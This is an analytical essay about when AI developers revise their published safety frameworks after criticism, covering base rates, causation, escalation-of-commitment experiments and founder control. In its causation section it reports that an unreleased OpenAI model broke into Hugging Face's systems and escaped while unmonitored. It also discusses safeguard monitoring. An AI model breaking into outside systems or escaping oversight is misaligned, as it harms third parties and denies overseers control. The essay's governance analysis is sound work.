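# Predicting when AI developers revise their safety strategies under outside criticism

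## What counts as revising a safety strategy, and what would a base rate measure?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems publish plans for keeping those systems from causing serious harm. A developer's safety strategy is its published plan and the reasoning behind it. Researchers, campaigners, customers, legislators and governments criticize these strategies and ask for changes, and sometimes a developer then changes something. How often developers make changes, in which direction, and whether the critics influenced them are separate questions. For example, a developer can revise its strategy extensively without acting on any of the criticism.

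The most formal part of a strategy is the safety framework, a document that sets out risk thresholds, tests and safeguards. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. In May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks, and to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law. All twelve frameworks provide for updates, so a new version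 does not by itself show that a developer has weakened its commitments.

A threshold works as an if-then rule. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, OpenAI announced that its Astra model was the first to meet this threshold and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections. OpenAI released the model with those protections in place two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

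Much of a developer's safety strategy lies outside its framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes layers of defence running from training to public release, and a developer can change its mind about an approach like that without changing any threshold in its framework. Revisions to frameworks are easier to count, though, because frameworks come in dated versions that anyone can compare.

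### What counts as a revision

The unit of comparison is the single commitment. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute that compares successive versions of the frameworks, defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change to it is material if it alters at least one of six things:

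- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- what the developer will disclose, and to whom
- the consequence that follows from a result

Rewording a commitment without changing its strength does not count as a revision, and neither does moving a paragraph. Microsoft once promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now promises to do so at least every twelve months. This change weakens the commitment, so it counts as a revision, although few readers would notice it.

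Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that a developer might tighten its internal processes while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse, and that without a change log outsiders struggle to tell adaptation from weakening. A count of revisions therefore measures changes in developers' public commitments, which are narrower than safety as a whole but are the part outsiders can check.

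Fixing a product doesn't count as revising a safety strategy. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that this could slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI said it would keep calibrating the checks to reduce needless interruptions. Tuning the monitor to stop fewer harmless tasks after customers complain would be a product fix, whereas withdrawing the published requirement to monitor Astra at all would be a strategy revision. However, enough tuning could make a safeguard ineffective without changing a word of the commitment, and the six-part test would miss that.

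### Who the critics are, and five ways an episode can end

Some critics want developers to be more cautious, and others want them to be less so. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, from the newsletter ailabwatch, called the April 2025 revision "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", above all on misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, from the newsletter thezvi, objected to the framework's underlying approach, which covers only dangers that someone can name and measure in advance. By contrast, a customer whose harmless work keeps triggering a safeguard has reason to want it loosened, and a government may see a restriction as an obstacle to its own uses of the technology.

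To count anything, one has to divide these complaints into criticism episodes, each a dated, public demand by outsiders that a named developer change a named commitment or practice. "Totally inadequate" is too vague to qualify. The same newsletter's complaint that OpenAI's sections on safeguards give no required level of assurance comes much closer to qualifying, because a reader can check whether the next version gives one.

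Suppose critics demand that a developer have outside experts test every high-risk model before release. The developer's framework currently promises such tests only when the developer thinks they are warranted. The episode can end in five ways.

| Outcome | What the developer does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | Changes the commitment as the critics asked | Outside testing becomes a duty for every high-risk model |
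| Partial concession | Moves in the requested direction but stops short | The duty covers biological risks only |
| Symbolic response | Answers the bad publicity and leaves the practice alone | The developer funds a university testing laboratory; the clause stays as it was |
| No change | Keeps both the clause and the practice, with no answer beyond defending them | The next version repeats the old clause |
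| Change against the critics | Moves in the opposite direction | The clause on outside testing disappears |

The coder has to fix a time window beforehand, say twelve months, because otherwise any case coded "no change" could still become a revision later. The coder also has to read the new text and not the announcement, so a promise to revise counts as a revision only when the revised text appears. For example, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its framework, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, still described a framework for its new training safeguards as work in progress.

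The same revision can be coded as a concession or as a move against the critics, depending on what they demanded. Meta's framework used to rule out external release of a model in its "high" risk band, but since April 2026 it has allowed release if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. That change goes against critics who wanted more caution, but it would count as a concession if a customer group had asked Meta to stop treating "high" as a bar to release. The percentage of episodes that end in concession therefore means little unless we know what the critics in the sample wanted.

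### Base rates, and what to divide by

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases in which the outcome occurred. The cases chosen as comparable form the reference class, and most disagreement about base rates is about which cases to include.

Take some invented numbers. Among 200 past campaigns against large companies, the company gave way in 50, so the base rate is 25%. Somebody objects that AI developers are not like soft-drink makers and proposes a class of only AI cases. There are five, and the developer gave way in two, which makes 40%. The narrower class fits better and tells us less. The Wilson interval, which Zhu uses for the small samples in the framework record, puts a range around the observed share when the outcome occurred in $k$ of $n$ cases:

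$$\frac{k+\tfrac{1}{2}z^2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}}$$

With $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, 50 out of 200 gives a range of about 20% to 31%. Two out of five gives 12% to 77%, which is too wide to tell whether developers rarely or usually yield. A sensible forecaster starts from the rate in the broad class and adjusts it slightly for the few close cases.

The choice of denominator matters just as much and is easier to overlook. Over four years, for example, a developer might face twenty criticism episodes, publish three revised versions of its framework, and make two concessions, each in a different version.

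- Per episode, it concedes 2 times in 20, or 10%.
- Per revised version, 2 of 3 contain a concession, or 67%.
- Per year, it makes one concession every two years.

"This company almost never listens" and "most of its revisions give critics something" are both true of the same company, so the right rate depends on the question. A campaigner deciding whether to publish a demand needs the rate per episode, a reader wondering what the next version will contain needs the rate per version, and someone forecasting to a deadline needs the rate per year.

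Each denominator has its own defects. When several groups make the same demand, it gets counted as several episodes. Two revisions in twenty episodes is a rate of 10%, but if twelve of the twenty were copies of one complaint, merging them leaves nine episodes and raises the rate to 22%. People also tend to remember the episodes that led to a revision, so a list drawn up from memory will overstate how often criticism succeeds.

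Versions differ in size, and some companies publish more of them than others. Of the nineteen pairs of consecutive versions in Zhu's collection, eight are Anthropic's, so a rate per version largely reflects one company. Developers also make some changes without issuing a new version. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework file but kept the same version label, and the new text no longer covered models that only match the most capable existing ones. A count of version numbers would miss that change. The unit used to count changes also affects the results. The share of material changes that developers' own accounts fail to identify was fifteen percentage points lower when Zhu counted by section of the document instead of by commitment.

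A rate per year has a unit of fixed length, but using it means assuming that the past pace will continue. That is doubtful in an industry whose products and legal duties both changed so much between 2023 and 2026.

### Did the critics cause it?

Calling a revision a concession means only that it came after the critics' demand and went the way they wanted, not that the demand caused it. OpenAI's planned rewrite of its framework meets both conditions. Ailabwatch called for stronger safeguards against misalignment in April 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced wider monitoring of training runs, a requirement for stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and a framework to match.

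OpenAI gave two other reasons. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early tests suggested that Astra might reach the Critical threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, gives the same two causes and adds that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped, a gap the new rule closes. OpenAI had also said in its April 2025 framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. The critics may still have influenced which changes OpenAI chose, but it was going to make some revision without them.

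Competition is another alternative explanation. The same framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and stays more protective than that developer. Developers also borrow from each other. In footnotes, OpenAI likens its new reports on capabilities and safeguards to Anthropic's, and says Meta's framework informed its criteria for which dangers to track.

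Legal requirements can also prompt revisions. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with requirements in California and the European Union. Microsoft says in its change log that it adopted a new review schedule to align with "regulatory obligations", and the twelve-month interval matches the one in the EU's code of practice for AI developers. In Microsoft's case, legal alignment accompanied a weaker promise. Law also makes it harder to record what caused a revision, because legislators are critics too, and campaigners who fail to persuade a company may persuade a legislature. It seems best to record law as the cause of such a revision and to treat any influence the campaigners had as indirect.

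The most direct evidence that critics influenced a revision is the developer's own statement, but it needs careful reading because companies have reasons to thank critics they ignored and to leave out those whose advice they followed. In 2025, OpenAI named two rivals as influences and acknowledged outside researchers only in general terms. This is weak evidence that any particular critic had influence, but it doesn't rule that out.

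A revision that follows criticism may have happened anyway. If a developer revises about once a year at random moments, the chance that a revision follows any given date within $t$ years is $1-e^{-t}$, or 22% within three months and 63% within twelve. A critic who waits a year will therefore usually see a new version, even if the criticism had no effect. Timing becomes useful evidence of influence when the revision comes within days or weeks of the criticism and no revision was due.

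Matching wording is better evidence of outside influence. Zhu gives the example of Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which promises a change log with justifications within thirty days of a material update, in language that follows California's act almost word for word. If a developer adopted a critic's unusual phrase, or an oddly specific number from an open letter, it would be similarly hard to believe that the match was a coincidence. A demand for "more transparency" is too general to provide such evidence, since any developer might have arrived at the idea alone.

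A last check is whether developers also revised their frameworks when nobody had pressed them on the same point. California's act took effect on 1 January 2026. xAI issued a new version of its framework two days earlier, Anthropic and Microsoft revised theirs in February, and Meta and Google DeepMind followed in April. A critic who published a demand to any of these five companies in early December would have seen a new version within five months.

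## Do leaders hold on to a strategy that is going badly?

A company may have good reasons to keep its strategy after outsiders criticize it, but its leaders may also find it hard to give up something they chose and paid for. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people continue, or even increase, their investment in a course of action after signs that it is failing. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, describe three elements of such situations: someone has put money, time or effort into an initial choice, has received bad news about it, and can still either continue or withdraw.

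Much of the research goes back to an experiment published in 1976 by the organisational psychologist Barry Staw, who concluded that people commit most to a failing project when they chose it themselves. If he is right, critics should have the least success with leaders who designed the strategy being criticised. Later attempts to repeat the experiment support a weaker version of Staw's conclusion.

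### Staw's experiment

Staw gave 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois a three-step task in which they made financial decisions for an imaginary company whose income was falling.

1. The company has $10 million to put into one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students chose the division themselves. Others learned that another financial officer had already chosen.
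2. Five years pass in the story, and the student sees the financial results. In one version the chosen division has returned to profit while the other has kept declining. In the other version the chosen division has sunk further and its rival has recovered.
3. The student receives another $20 million and divides it between the two divisions in any proportion.

Staw measured commitment as the share of the $20 million that went to the division that had received the first $10 million. The first step of the experiment varied personal responsibility, and the second varied the outcome. Staw used the same sets of figures for both divisions and swapped the division names on them, so a general liking for consumer goods couldn't produce the result.

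Students who had made the first choice gave that division more money than students who had inherited it. The difference was a Cohen's *d* of 0.49, where *d* is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Students also gave more after bad results than after good ones (*d* = 0.55). Those who had made the first choice and then saw bad results gave more than these two effects would add up to ($F(1,235) = 5.56$). This interaction made the experiment famous, because people seemed to be putting more money into a failure to prove themselves right.

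Dhanda and colleagues ran the same procedure online with 400 Americans. These are their average allocations to the originally chosen division, in millions of dollars out of 20:

| | Participant made the first choice | Participant inherited the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Division did badly | 8.41 | 6.99 |

The effect of responsibility replicated, at *d* = 0.41. The effect of the outcome was about as large as Staw's but in the opposite direction, with more money going to divisions that had done well. The interaction between responsibility and outcome was no longer significant ($F(1,396) = 1.20$, $p = 0.27$).

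Participants who had picked a failing division gave it 42% of the new money, less than an even split. On average they were cutting back, but by less than people who had inherited the same failure. The funding gap between people who had chosen a division and people who had inherited it was $1.42 million after bad results and $2.47 million after good ones. If people favoured their own choice to excuse a failure, the gap should have been wider after bad results.

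The responsibility effect may instead reflect people's preferences, an interpretation Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey proposed in 2009. People who choose a division presumably see something in it, whereas the experimenters assigned the inherited choice at random, so many inheritors would have preferred the other division from the start. On that view, a leader who keeps a strategy may simply still think it is the best one.

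### The other replications

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), found even less evidence of an effect. They translated Staw's materials into Polish, recruited 425 people and analysed 365 after removing those who finished suspiciously fast or slowly. Responsibility made no detectable difference ($p = 0.83$), nor did its combination with failure ($p = 0.70$). Participants "simply invested more in more promising projects". The sample had an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as *d* = 0.26, so an effect of the size Staw reported would probably have shown up.

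Staw asked the students who made the first choice to justify it briefly in writing. Białek and colleagues dropped this step because it was not part of the hypothesis and could improve people's memory of the material. The omission may matter, because if people escalate to justify themselves, writing down their reasons may be part of what commits them to their choice. AI developers publish their reasoning at length, which is fairly similar to the step Białek and colleagues left out.

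The other evidence is mixed. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) tested decisions about advertising and product design and found little evidence of escalation in seven comparisons. Białek and colleagues list one earlier study that found escalation in simulated managerial decisions and another that found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) examined whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation. *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, codes their outcome as mixed.

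Dhanda and colleagues also tested responsibility with a different story, in which 568 participants imagined a $10 bet on whether a bus would come soon. Those who imagined making the bet themselves were no keener to continue it than those who imagined taking it over from a friend.

People show a modest tendency to favour their own earlier choices, though it appears in some samples and not in others. Close replications have given little support to the stronger claim that people responsible for a decision invest more in it when it fails. Forecasters therefore have some reason to expect the leader who chose a strategy to be slower to change it than a newcomer would be, but little reason to expect failure to increase that leader's commitment.

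### Why a leader might hold on

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. Withdrawing means admitting a mistake, while investing more might still prove the leader right. A leader who thinks this way would resist most when critics present the strategy as that leader's personal error, and a successor would have much less to defend.

According to the sunk-cost explanation, leaders continue because stopping would make the money already spent feel wasted, even though they can't recover it and it shouldn't affect the decision. This doesn't depend on pride, so a successor who takes over the strategy should feel the same reluctance to stop. The sunk-cost explanation has the broadest support. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled more than 160 studies of what drives escalation and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent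 more money and time. However, pooling can't correct for unpublished studies that found no effect. Projects on which more has been spent also tend to be closer to completion, which is a good reason to continue.

In a safety strategy, the sunk costs are things like test suites, monitoring systems and specialist teams. Critics should find it easier to get a developer to change a part of its strategy that no engineering work depends on than a part it has spent two years implementing.

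A third explanation comes from research on risk. Many people who would turn down a gamble when they are ahead will accept one when they are behind. If they have to choose between a certain loss of $5 million and a coin flip between losing $10 million and losing nothing, they take the coin flip, although the average loss is the same. Continuing with a failing project is that kind of gamble. Martens and Orzen (2021), in *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, tested Staw's idea using the standard methods of experimental economics. Their subjects reacted differently to bad news when the news came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment, so loss and responsibility may work together.

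With an AI developer, it is hard to tell which option is the gamble. Keeping a strict promise while competitors move ahead is risky, and so is dropping it and hoping that nothing goes wrong. We can use the explanation to predict a leader's choice only once we know which loss the leader has in mind.

Leaders may also want to save face. Conceding in public means admitting the error in front of the people who pointed it out, so leaders could be less likely to concede after public criticism than after a private conversation. A leader might also change the practice and deny that critics influenced the decision, or revise the written strategy without mentioning the change. Still, some audiences think worse of stubbornness than of a change of mind. The same leader would face opposing pressure from investors who prize consistency and legislators who want a problem fixed.

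The last explanation is that holding on may be bad for the company but good for the manager. In a 1989 paper that Martens and Orzen cite, Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut explain escalation by reputation and by information that only managers have. Suppose a manager learns before anyone else that a project is failing. Cancelling it would reveal the manager's bad judgement at once, while continuing would hide it for another year. Outsiders' arguments would not sway such a manager much, because the manager already knows the project is failing. A leak or a public accident would, because the bad judgement could no longer be hidden.

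Leaders can persist with a troubled strategy without making any error of judgement. In *The Dynamics of the Escalation Phenomenon*, Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues built a computer model of repeated investment that produces the same pattern with no decision errors. Spending more on a troubled strategy therefore does not by itself show that a company is biased.

### The urge to do something

Bad news also makes people want to act, and whether they commit more to a failing project depends partly on which option looks like acting. *When Action-Inaction Framing Leads to Higher Escalation of Commitment* (Feldman and Wong, 2018) tested this in four experiments. Participants imagined being a vice president who had started a project to hide planes from radar. The company had spent $5 million of an estimated $10 million when a competitor launched a better product.

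In one version, the project would close unless the vice president authorized more money. In the other, it would continue unless the vice president stopped it. Participants then rated their willingness to proceed on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | Continuing requires action | Stopping requires action | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 | 39.8 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 53.5 | 45.0 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 49.5 | 38.9 | 0.31 |
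| 4 (after time to reflect) | 54.3 | 44.0 | 0.41 |

Pooling the four experiments gives *d* = 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.53). The second experiment is inconclusive on its own, since its interval runs from slightly below zero to 0.58, but all four effects are in the same direction. In the first experiment, participants were more willing to stop in the second version, even though stopping there also meant breaking a long-term commitment.

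Some critics want commitments to expire unless leaders renew them, but this could make leaders more willing to keep a strategy that is going badly. Renewal makes continuing the active choice, and in these experiments that made people more willing to continue after bad news. The experiments used a hypothetical radar project, which differs greatly from a company's safety strategy, so they are only a reason to test expiry clauses before relying on them. Leaders who want to be seen acting can also add a new programme to the old strategy, in which case their urge to act would not help critics get what they demand.

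### What makes leaders let go

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several techniques for getting people out of losing projects. Three worked best:

- making a bad outcome less threatening to the decision-maker
- setting minimum targets in advance, with a change of policy if the project misses them
- judging decision-makers on how they reached the decision and not on how it turned out

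The last of these techniques now looks doubtful. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce the effects of holding people accountable for process or for outcome, using materials as close to the original as they could make them, and failed. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger accountability treatment. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists the replication as failed. The other two techniques have not been retested in this way, so the evidence for them is mainly the 1992 comparison.

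The technique that Simonson and Staw tested would need a target for the safety strategy itself, such as a promise to replace a monitoring system if it misses more than a stated share of planted attacks. Safety frameworks already contain targets of another kind, such as OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which is based on how dangerous a model is and triggers the existing strategy when crossed. The technique also works only if the target doesn't change, and developers can change the targets in their frameworks because they write the frameworks themselves.

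Another remedy is to give the second decision to somebody who did not make the first. Dunegan and co-authors tested this advice in a working organisation because most of the evidence for it came from students in controlled settings. They found conditional support for separating the two decisions, but none for the idea that lowering a project's risk of failure reduces escalation. Given that conditional support and the mixed result from Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, a change of leader is only a moderately promising sign that a contested strategy will change.

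The Shoreham nuclear power plant on Long Island, New York, is a classic example from outside the laboratory of leaders holding on to a failing project. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the 1960s at an estimated cost of $75 million. By 1989, when the company agreed to close it, the plant had cost more than $5 billion and had never operated commercially. Opponents had fought the project for years. In 1983 the surrounding county concluded that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in emergency planning, but the company kept seeking permission to open the plant. It gave up after New York State offered a settlement that let it hand over the plant and raise electricity rates.

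That ending fits the advice to make failure less threatening, because the company could abandon the plant and survive. Shoreham also fits several of the rival explanations. The sunk costs were enormous, and a regulated utility could hope to recover them from its customers if the plant opened, so the company may have persisted partly for ordinary financial reasons. Researchers study Shoreham because it went so badly wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often companies behave this way.

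### Does any of this apply to AI developers?

Staw's participants saw a table showing five years of falling profits. Critics of an AI developer usually offer arguments instead, and other critics may demand the opposite. A leader who rejects an argument is not ignoring evidence of failure, and may be right. Refusing a demand counts as escalation only if there is also some sign that the strategy isn't working, such as a failed safeguard or an accident it was meant to prevent.

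OpenAI had evidence of that kind after the Hugging Face breach, and it then announced wider monitoring, apparently in response to the failure. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Cutting Your Losses* defines de-escalation broadly, to include redirecting a project as well as abandoning it. Under that definition, replacing a failed method is de-escalation. Spending more on the same method is escalation, even if the developer presents it as a response to criticism. The announcement alone does not show which OpenAI did, because wider monitoring could be a correction or more of the old approach.

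A more serious problem is that a developer follows two courses of action at once, building more capable models and keeping promises about safety. Most of the money goes into the models, so sunk costs and the wish to recover losses apply mainly to them. When a safety promise gets in the way, a leader who is escalating commitment to the models would weaken the promise. Escalation theory can therefore predict that leaders will be stubborn about development but very flexible about safety commitments, so anyone using the theory first has to specify which course of action they mean.

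The experiments also measure something different from what a forecaster needs. An effect size describes the distance between two groups. If scores in both groups follow a normal curve with equal spread, the chance that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower one is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the responsibility effect of 0.41, that chance is 61%, compared with 50% if responsibility made no difference.

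The experiment measures how much designing a strategy adds to a leader's inclination to keep it, but we have to count what companies actually did to learn how often leaders reverse course. Suppose a leader holds on whenever an underlying inclination passes some threshold, and having designed the strategy raises that inclination by 0.41 standard deviations. If 10% of successors would hold on, 19% of leaders who designed the strategy would. That 19% rises to 66% if half of successors would hold on, and to 95% if 90% of them would.

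The base rate at which companies change strategy already reflects whatever effect pride, sunk costs and reputation have on their leaders. A forecaster who lowers that rate to account for escalation of commitment would therefore count those effects twice. An adjustment makes sense only when a leader differs from the typical executive. A founder who wrote the strategy and is hard to replace might differ in this way.

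### Predictions that the record could still contradict

Each explanation implies a pattern that someone could look for in dated criticism episodes and successive versions of the frameworks.

| If this drives persistence | Expect to find | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-justification | Contested commitments change more often after their main author hands over | Authors revise their own commitments as readily as successors do |
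| Sunk cost | Commitments with expensive systems behind them outlast cheap ones | Cost makes no difference to how long a commitment lasts |
| Risk-seeking after losses | Developers that are losing ground keep failing safeguards longer than developers that are ahead | Both replace failing safeguards equally fast |
| Saving face | Developers leave changes out of their own accounts most often where critics attacked in public | Developers report attacked and unattacked clauses equally openly |
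| Private incentives | Revisions follow leaks and accidents that expose what managers already knew | Revisions come just as often without any exposure |

An advocate of Anthropic's original approach led the revision that dropped the company's promise to pause. This is some evidence against a simple version of self-justification, in which leaders keep a strategy because they once backed it. But it is only one case, and that person may have had other reasons that outweighed any reluctance to change course.

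Sorting episodes by whether the leader who devised the strategy was still in charge, and whether critics could point to an actual failure, would match Staw's design most closely. If Staw's original result holds, leaders who devised the strategy and then faced a failure should be the most stubborn group. If Dhanda and colleagues' result holds, those who devised the strategy should be somewhat more stubborn than their successors with or without a failure, and both groups should be more willing to change after one.

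There are probably too few episodes to tell whether leaders who wrote a strategy revise it less often than their successors do. If the revision rate were 30% under authors and 50% under successors, a study would need roughly 90 independent episodes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With a record as small as Zhu's nineteen pairs of versions, only a much larger difference would be detectable.

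Changes of leadership are hard to interpret as well. Boards often replace an executive because a strategy has failed, so a revision under the successor may be due more to the failure than to the new person. The clearest evidence would come from leaders who devised a strategy and then left for unrelated reasons, such as illness or a job elsewhere, while criticism of the strategy continued.

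## Does founder control make a company less likely to change course?

A founder who designed a company's strategy and has enough votes to stay in charge seems least likely to abandon it. Critics often press a chief executive through directors and shareholders who could appoint someone else, but a founder with a majority of the votes can ignore that pressure. Founders may also see the company as their life's work and take criticism of its strategy personally.

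The same power could make a founder quicker to change. Most chief executives who want to drop a strategy must first persuade a board, and perhaps some large investors, whereas a founder in full control can decide alone. A founder who can't be fired also risks less by admitting a mistake, and so has less reason to hide a failing project than a manager worried about their next job.

Most studies of founders test neither argument, because they measure how long founders stay in office or how much their companies are worth, not whether the companies reverse their strategies. Tenure doesn't show whether a company changed strategy, since a founder can change it several times in twenty years and a successor can keep the existing one.

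### What happens when a founder leaves

Kim and Kim (2024), in *Founder Turnover and Organizational Change*, used US Census data on 33,000 startups from 1990 to 2015 to measure directly whether each firm changed industry or location. Boards often remove founders when a company is already in trouble. To study departures unrelated to strategy, Kim and Kim compared startups whose founders died prematurely with similar ones whose founders remained.

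Startups became less likely to change after the founder's death. The size of the drop is uncertain because two articles about the same research, each from the school of one of its authors, give different figures. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* gives about 24%, and Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* gives about 50%. If a startup had a 10% chance of moving after its founder died, its chance with the founder alive would be about 13% by the first figure and 20% by the second. The effect was larger in recessions.

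Kim and Kim attribute their finding to founders' unusual ability to gather the money and people that a change requires. Rice Business gives the example of J. Willard Marriott, who started with a root beer stand, added hot food because root beer sold badly in winter, and later moved into hotels. It contrasts him with Tim Westergren, co-founder of the internet radio company Pandora, who kept to curated stations while Spotify let listeners choose any song.

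The effect was weaker when the founder had more experience in the same industry, which suggests that experts are more attached to existing practices. Anthropic's founders would belong to this group, since they had worked on AI at OpenAI.

The study has other limits. A sudden death can leave a firm without its best salesperson and its main contact with the bank, so the firm may be unable to change even if the survivors want to. A planned handover does much less damage. The study compares firms with and without their founders, but doesn't measure how many votes the founders held. Moving a small firm to another industry is also a much bigger step than rewriting a safety commitment, and it didn't require outside pressure. The results count against the idea that founders are generally an obstacle to change, but they don't show that a controlling founder will change course in response to criticism.

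Older research pointed the other way. Haveman and Khaire (2004) cite studies from 1963 to 1992 to support the view that a company's strategic orientation often changes after its founder leaves, partly because successors typically come from outside. But the same thing may have caused both the departure and the change. Premature deaths mostly avoid this problem, so Kim and Kim's result deserves more weight.

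Evidence from larger companies is similar. *Founder CEOs and innovation* (2020) covers US listed companies whose chief executives died suddenly between 1979 and 2002. Switching from a founder to a professional manager was associated with a 43.8% fall in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Founders seem to bring something new to their companies that successors don't replace, but a company can produce many inventions without changing its strategy.

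None of these companies was facing public criticism. *Drivers of Corporate Social Responsibility*, a study of why firms withdrew from Russia, is closer in that respect, although it covers powerful chief executives in general rather than founders specifically. Firms whose chief executive also chaired the board were less likely to defy critics openly by announcing that they would stay in Russia. They may not have been more likely to withdraw, since a firm could keep trading there without announcing it.

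### How long founders stay and what their companies are worth

Founders usually keep control of a listed company through dual-class shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, while the founder and other insiders hold shares with more, often ten. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) found that the proportion of US companies listing with unequal votes rose from about 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Critics of dual-class shares say they make founders impossible to remove.

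Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025), in *CEO Turnover at Dual-Class Firms*, tested this claim on venture-backed American companies that went public between 2002 and 2020. They matched 79 dual-class companies with 158 single-class ones of similar size, age and industry, and followed the chief executives until July 2025.

| | Dual-class | Single-class |
|---|---|---|
| Median time from flotation to the chief executive's departure | 5.6 years | 4.4 years |
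| Companies where an acquisition, liquidation or delisting ended the chief executive's tenure | 16% | 32% |
| Companies where the chief executive resigned or the board made a replacement | 38% | 39% |
| Chance of such a resignation or replacement in a given year | 7.0% | 7.6% |

Chief executives of dual-class companies lasted longer than those of single-class companies, mainly because their companies were acquired less often. Boards replaced them about as often, and poor results put their jobs at about the same risk. Aran and colleagues estimate that 66% of departures at dual-class companies would not have happened if the company had performed well, compared with 59% at single-class companies, a difference that could easily be chance.

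Dual-class shares often provide less control than people assume. The chief executives in the dual-class group held 25.6% of the votes on average, and only 11 of the 79 held a majority. The two founders of the ride-hailing company Lyft together had about 48% of the votes after it went public in 2019, and an investors' association warned that they would rule "as supreme monarchs in perpetuity". Four years later, the founder who was chief executive stepped down and an outsider replaced him. Because the sample includes only 11 majority holders, the study provides little evidence about founders who hold most of the votes. Founders who negotiate extra votes may also differ from other founders in ways that matching can't account for.

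Adams and Ferreira reached a similar conclusion from 3,290 stock market flotations between 2000 and 2025. Founders who gave up the top job did so after an average of 5.16 years at dual-class companies and 5.39 years at single-class ones. Among companies with records seven years after listing, founders were still in charge at 75% of dual-class companies and 67% of single-class ones, but this comparison leaves out companies that had been bought or had failed by then.

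The best-known finding about founder control is that it is associated with lower company valuations. In *The throne vs. the kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American startups using data collected between 2005 and 2012. Founders can keep control by remaining chief executive and by controlling the board, and each of these was associated with a valuation 17.1% to 22.0% lower. The difference was particularly large for startups at least three years old. Valuation here means the share price in the latest funding round multiplied by the number of shares that existed before it.

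Wasserman explains founders' choices about control as a trade-off between control and growth, rather than as stubbornness. Startups need money and experienced people to grow, and founders often have to give up shares and board seats to get them. Lew Cirne, who founded the software company Wily Technology, raised two large rounds of funding and gave investors three of the five board seats. When it was time for another round, the board replaced him with a more experienced manager. A founder who refuses such deals keeps control of a smaller company, but may still change its strategy often.

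Other researchers have asked whether replacing the founder helps. Ewens and Marx, in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, first found that startups did worse after investors replaced a founder. They then estimated the effect of replacement using changes to non-compete laws in 14 US states, which made outside executives easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to any one startup, and found that replacement improved performance. Thompson and Chen (2015), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs*, studied 4,172 Danish startups and found that those that replaced the founder failed much more often, but the survivors grew considerably faster. A new manager might get better results by reversing the founder's strategy or by carrying it out more competently, and performance figures can't distinguish the two.

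### Founders' confidence and the culture they leave behind

An overconfident founder might dismiss critics even without any formal protection. In *Are Founder CEOs More Overconfident Than Professional CEOs?*, Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017) compared founder and professional CEOs at large American companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and more often issued profit forecasts that turned out too high. These are good measures of optimism about the business. An executive who is too optimistic about next quarter's profits may well be too optimistic about a safety plan, but nobody has shown that one predicts the other.

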